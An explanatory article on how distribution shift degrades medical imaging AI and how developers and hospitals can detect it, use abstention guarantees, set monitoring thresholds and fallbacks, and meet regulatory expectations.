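The shift in the ratio of men to women would have done little harm, since the diagnostic model caught 66% of the cases that needed referral in both sexes. It caught 82% in patients with other diseases and 58% in those without, so a shift in the proportion of these patients could do more harm. The test detected that shift easily, but other harmful shifts may be harder to detect.

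Checking individual images for anomalies would have missed most of these shifts. If a clinic starts seeing almost no men, for example, each image from a woman still looks ordinary, and the change is only visible across a batch of images.

Once a test has found a shift, developers need to know its type. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that first compares new and reference images by the diagnostic model's outputs, which are sensitive to changes in prevalence, and by general image features, which are sensitive to changes of scanner or population. If either comparison finds a shift, the method estimates the new prevalence, resamples the reference images to match it, and compares the features again. If the features no longer differ, the method attributes the shift to prevalence.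 If they still differ, the inputs have changed in some other way, and another comparison of the outputs indicates whether prevalence changed as well.

With 500 images, the method correctly identified 91% of prevalence shifts and 87% of covariate shifts on average. It correctly identified 75% of simultaneous changes in prevalence and patients' sex. The method does not need diagnoses from the new hospital, but because it does not use them, it has no category for concept shift.

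### Why input checks can't detect a pure concept shift

In a pure concept shift, P(Y | X) changes while the distribution of inputs, P(X), stays the same. A model's output f(X) depends only on the input, so the distribution of outputs stays the same too. A test on inputs or outputs will therefore raise an alarm no more often than its false-alarm rate, however many patients it covers.

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) gives the example of a new clinical guideline that changes the diagnosis for patients with the same features. Suppose a guideline lowers the blood-sugar level that defines a disease, and 60 of every 1,000 patients fall between the old and new levels. A model that still applies the old definition misses all 60, even though the patient population is the same as last year's.

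Detecting this requires correct answers from the new period. In the version that Guan and colleagues describe, a monitor raises an alarm when

m(f; recent cases) < m(f; validation cases) − δ,

where m is a measure such as accuracy and δ is the largest acceptable drop. A large drop doesn't take many cases to detect. Suppose a hospital confirms the diagnoses of 50 randomly chosen patients each month and investigates if model B got at least 16 wrong. At B's usual error rate of 20%, this happens by chance in about 3% of months. If the new image-processing software has raised the rate to 40%, the check detects it in the first month about 90% of the time.

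Rare diseases make monitoring harder. In the emergency departments where 2.1% of visits involved sepsis, finding 50 cases would take about 2,400 visits. Correct answers can also arrive late, as in silent trials, so monitoring of five-year survival predictions will always be five years behind.

Treatment can change the outcome a model is predicting before anyone records that outcome. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), a review by an expert group convened by the UK's medical device regulator, discusses this problem for sepsis. Acting early on a model's warning can alter the patient's condition, the tests that doctors order, and how both relate to the recorded diagnosis.

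Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 50 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment. Early antibiotics prevent it in 20 of them, so the hospital records only 30 cases. The share of correct warnings then appears to have fallen from 50% to 30% because the warnings led to effective treatment. Retraining on these records could cause the new model to underestimate the risk to such patients if they are left untreated.

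If doctors order a confirming test only for patients the model flags, the cases it misses never enter the records. Testing a random sample of the other patients would solve this, at some cost, but would not show what would have happened to the treated patients without treatment.

### A guarantee for systems that may refuse

Monitoring detects a shift only after enough patients have passed through the system. Abstention could protect some of those patients. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) proved a guarantee that, under three assumptions, holds for any new distribution of inputs, without a declared set of shifts.

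1. The correct yes-or-no answer for a given input is the same in training and in use.
2. Some rule in a known class C gives the correct answer every time.
3. The developers have n labelled training examples and n unlabelled examples from the new setting.

The complexity of the class is measured by its VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible combination. Let ε be

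√(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the system gives wrong answers on at most a fraction 2ε of new cases and refuses to answer at most a fraction ε of cases like those in training.

The algorithm, Rejectron, first trains an ordinary model. It then searches the class for a rule that agrees with this model on the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the new ones. It abstains on every input where the two disagree, and repeats the search until no remaining disagreement is large enough to matter.

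In the earlier example of a pale patch on the lung, one rule treats the patch as disease and the other treats it as an artefact, so they disagree on every image with a patch. If both rules are in the class and patches are common enough, the system abstains on those images instead of deciding whether the patch is disease or an artefact.

The proof depends on the correct rule being in the class. That rule and the trained model both get every training example right, so they agree on those examples. If the model still got many new cases wrong, the correct rule would disagree with it on those cases, and the search would have continued.

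The guarantee needs a lot of data. For d = 10 and δ = 5%, a million labelled and a million unlabelled examples give an ε of about 3.4%. The system then answers wrongly in at most 6.8% of new cases and refuses at most 3.4% of familiar ones. With 10,000 examples of each kind, the limit on wrong answers is 57%, which is higher than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no method can make the error and refusals shrink faster than √(d/n) for every class of this size.

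The 6.8% is a share of all new cases, including those the system refuses. If the system answers only one case in ten, up to 68% of its answers could be wrong.

### When the system refuses everything

The theorem limits needless refusals only on training-like cases. For new cases, the limit is

refusals on new cases ≤ refusals on training-like cases + TV(P, Q).

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between a set of inputs' probability under the training distribution P and its probability under the new distribution Q. If 30% of the new images have a patch and the rest look like the training images, the distance is 30%, so the system may refuse up to 33.4% of images. If new software leaves a mark on every image, the distance is 100%, and the system may refuse them all.

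*Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) points out that a low refusal rate on the new distribution is impossible in general, because that distribution may have little in common with the training distribution. For example, a system trained only on chest X-rays shouldn't have to diagnose photographs of skin. The guarantee therefore limits wrong answers but doesn't ensure that patients will get an answer.

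It doesn't cover concept shift either, because concept shift violates the first assumption. At the second hospital, a system built this way might answer every case and have the same 50% error rate as model A.

The second assumption is also unrealistic for most medical tasks. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best available rule errs in a share η of cases, no method can guarantee errors and refusals below the order of √η, which is 10% when η is 1%. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a simple form of this trade-off between errors and refusals. If the relevant training and mismatch errors add up to 1%, a system can limit its wrong answers to about 10% if it may refuse 10% of familiar cases, or to about 20% if it may refuse only 5%.

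Rejectron also needs a batch of new cases before it can select which to refuse, so it doesn't suit a patient who needs an answer immediately. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that it can still help in retrospect, since a cluster of unusual lung scans might have drawn attention to COVID even if each scan had passed as normal by itself. They also warn against using the method where the training data underrepresent some group of people, because the refusals would fall mainly on that group.

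### Accepting or rejecting a whole batch

A system can also abstain from an entire setting, such as a new hospital. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) introduces a framework in which an algorithm receives labelled training data and unlabelled data from the new setting, then either supplies a model or rejects the setting. With high probability, any model it supplies must have low error in the new setting, and it must not reject the setting if the inputs there have the same distribution as in training.

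A common version compares averages, spreads and correlations in the two sets of inputs, rejects if they differ too much, and otherwise fits a model. Unlike an ordinary drift alarm, this test comes with a proof that, under the stated assumptions, any shift it accepts is harmless to the model. The known efficient algorithms cover fairly simple rules, such as a flat boundary between two classes, and training inputs from standard mathematical distributions, both much simpler than those involved in hospital imaging.

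The guarantee accounts for concept shift through λ, the lowest total error that any single rule in the class has across the two settings. Klivans and colleagues proved that the error limit must grow with λ. If the class contains only models A and B, their total errors across the two hospitals are 5% + 50% = 55% for A and 20% + 20% = 40% for B, so λ is 40%. A pure concept shift leaves the inputs unchanged, so the algorithm has to accept the new hospital, and only λ reflects the danger.

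Nobody at the hospital can observe this number directly. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) improves the error limit by removing a separate term for training error. The limit still includes λ, which Stavropoulos notes developers generally can't estimate without correct answers from the new setting.

Many practical systems use a simpler filter that tries to recognize unfamiliar inputs one at a time. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) examines when a system can learn to do this from familiar examples alone. Fang, Li and colleagues proved that it is impossible in general if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Even without overlap, it can be impossible, and standard fully connected neural networks can learn it only if the number of different inputs is finite.

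Detection is more promising when unfamiliar images differ clearly in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers should design different detectors for different situations rather than expect one to work in all of them. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* shows that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learning, which doesn't require a single amount of data to be enough for every case. Developers might then succeed eventually without knowing beforehand how many examples they need.

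### Fallbacks and shut-off rules

The safety of a refusal depends on what replaces the AI's answer. Suppose a hospital takes 200 X-rays a day and its radiologists can read 50 more a day than they do now. If the AI refuses 20% of the images, the radiologists can read all 40. If it refuses 30%, ten images a day go unread, and 300 are waiting after a month. Switching the AI off completely adds 150 a day to the queue. If a software upgrade caused refusals at many hospitals in the same week, they would also be competing for the same spare radiologists.

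Whether a refusal is worthwhile depends on how much harm it does compared with a wrong answer. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) assigns a fixed loss to each refusal. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a refusal has a loss of α, the system should refuse when its chance of error is above α. In a hospital with a radiologist on duty, α might be 0.1, and model B's ordinary error rate of 20% is already too high for it to work alone. In a clinic where patients wait ten weeks for a specialist, α might be 0.5. By this measure, the clinic should keep using B even after the new software raises its error rate to 40%.

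The comparison treats all mistakes as equally bad, which a doctor would dispute. It also requires the error rate, which a hospital doesn't know just after an undeclared shift. After an alarm, it may be sensible to keep the model running for a few days while radiologists check every answer. Their checks protect patients and provide the 50 confirmed cases needed to estimate the error rate.

Rotalinti and colleagues recommend setting warning and action thresholds in advance and matching the response to the speed and size of the change. For a sudden, large change in a diagnostic or triage system, they suggest temporarily suspending the system, investigating urgently or reporting to the authorities. A slow, small change in a screening tool may need only closer monitoring and a planned recalibration.

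Such a rule might have prompted an earlier review of the sepsis alert at Michigan. The hospital acted three to four weeks after its first COVID patient, and only after nurses complained. Going by the counts from 24 hospitals, a rule requiring a review once 14% of patients had an alert would have prompted one after two weeks. The reviewers would still have had to decide whether the model was failing or whether, with planned operations cancelled, the remaining patients were sicker.

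A shut-off rule also has to allow for failed repairs. AEGIS decides separately whether to release an updated model and whether the current one is still safe, so it can reject an update and raise an alarm at the same time. It did both in a simulation with real brain scans from different groups of patients, rejecting the ninth update, which outlined tumours less accurately than the last approved version. A drop from 0.91 to 0.90 in a score for the outlines on incoming scans triggered the alarm. A hospital that shut a system down for every drop that small would often be without it. Afdideh and colleagues describe their thresholds as illustrative and say that real ones should come from a formal risk analysis.

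### What regulators ask for

In September 2025, the FDA requested public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It asked which measures to track, where the data should come from, what should trigger a response and how clinicians interact with the devices. The request imposed no new monitoring duties, but it addressed the gradual decline in performance that adverse-event reports miss.

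The EU's Medical Devices Regulation already requires monitoring after sale. But Afdideh and colleagues find that neither the American nor the European framework specifies what level of performance is acceptable, or which measurements should trigger an update or a return to an earlier version.

The UK review doesn't set universal thresholds either. Rotalinti and colleagues argue that thresholds must depend on the use, because a screening tool can tolerate more false alarms than a triage system can tolerate missed cases. They treat drift as a normal part of a device's life and want manufacturers to plan for it, including through predetermined change control plans. The review is an expert group's consensus and has no legal force.

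According to the review, emerging guidance makes the manufacturer mainly responsible for monitoring, while regulators rely on audits and reporting duties. But the hospital upgrades the scanner, holds the diagnoses and decides whom to treat. A contract could require the hospital to tell the manufacturer about each upgrade and to confirm a small random sample of cases afterwards.
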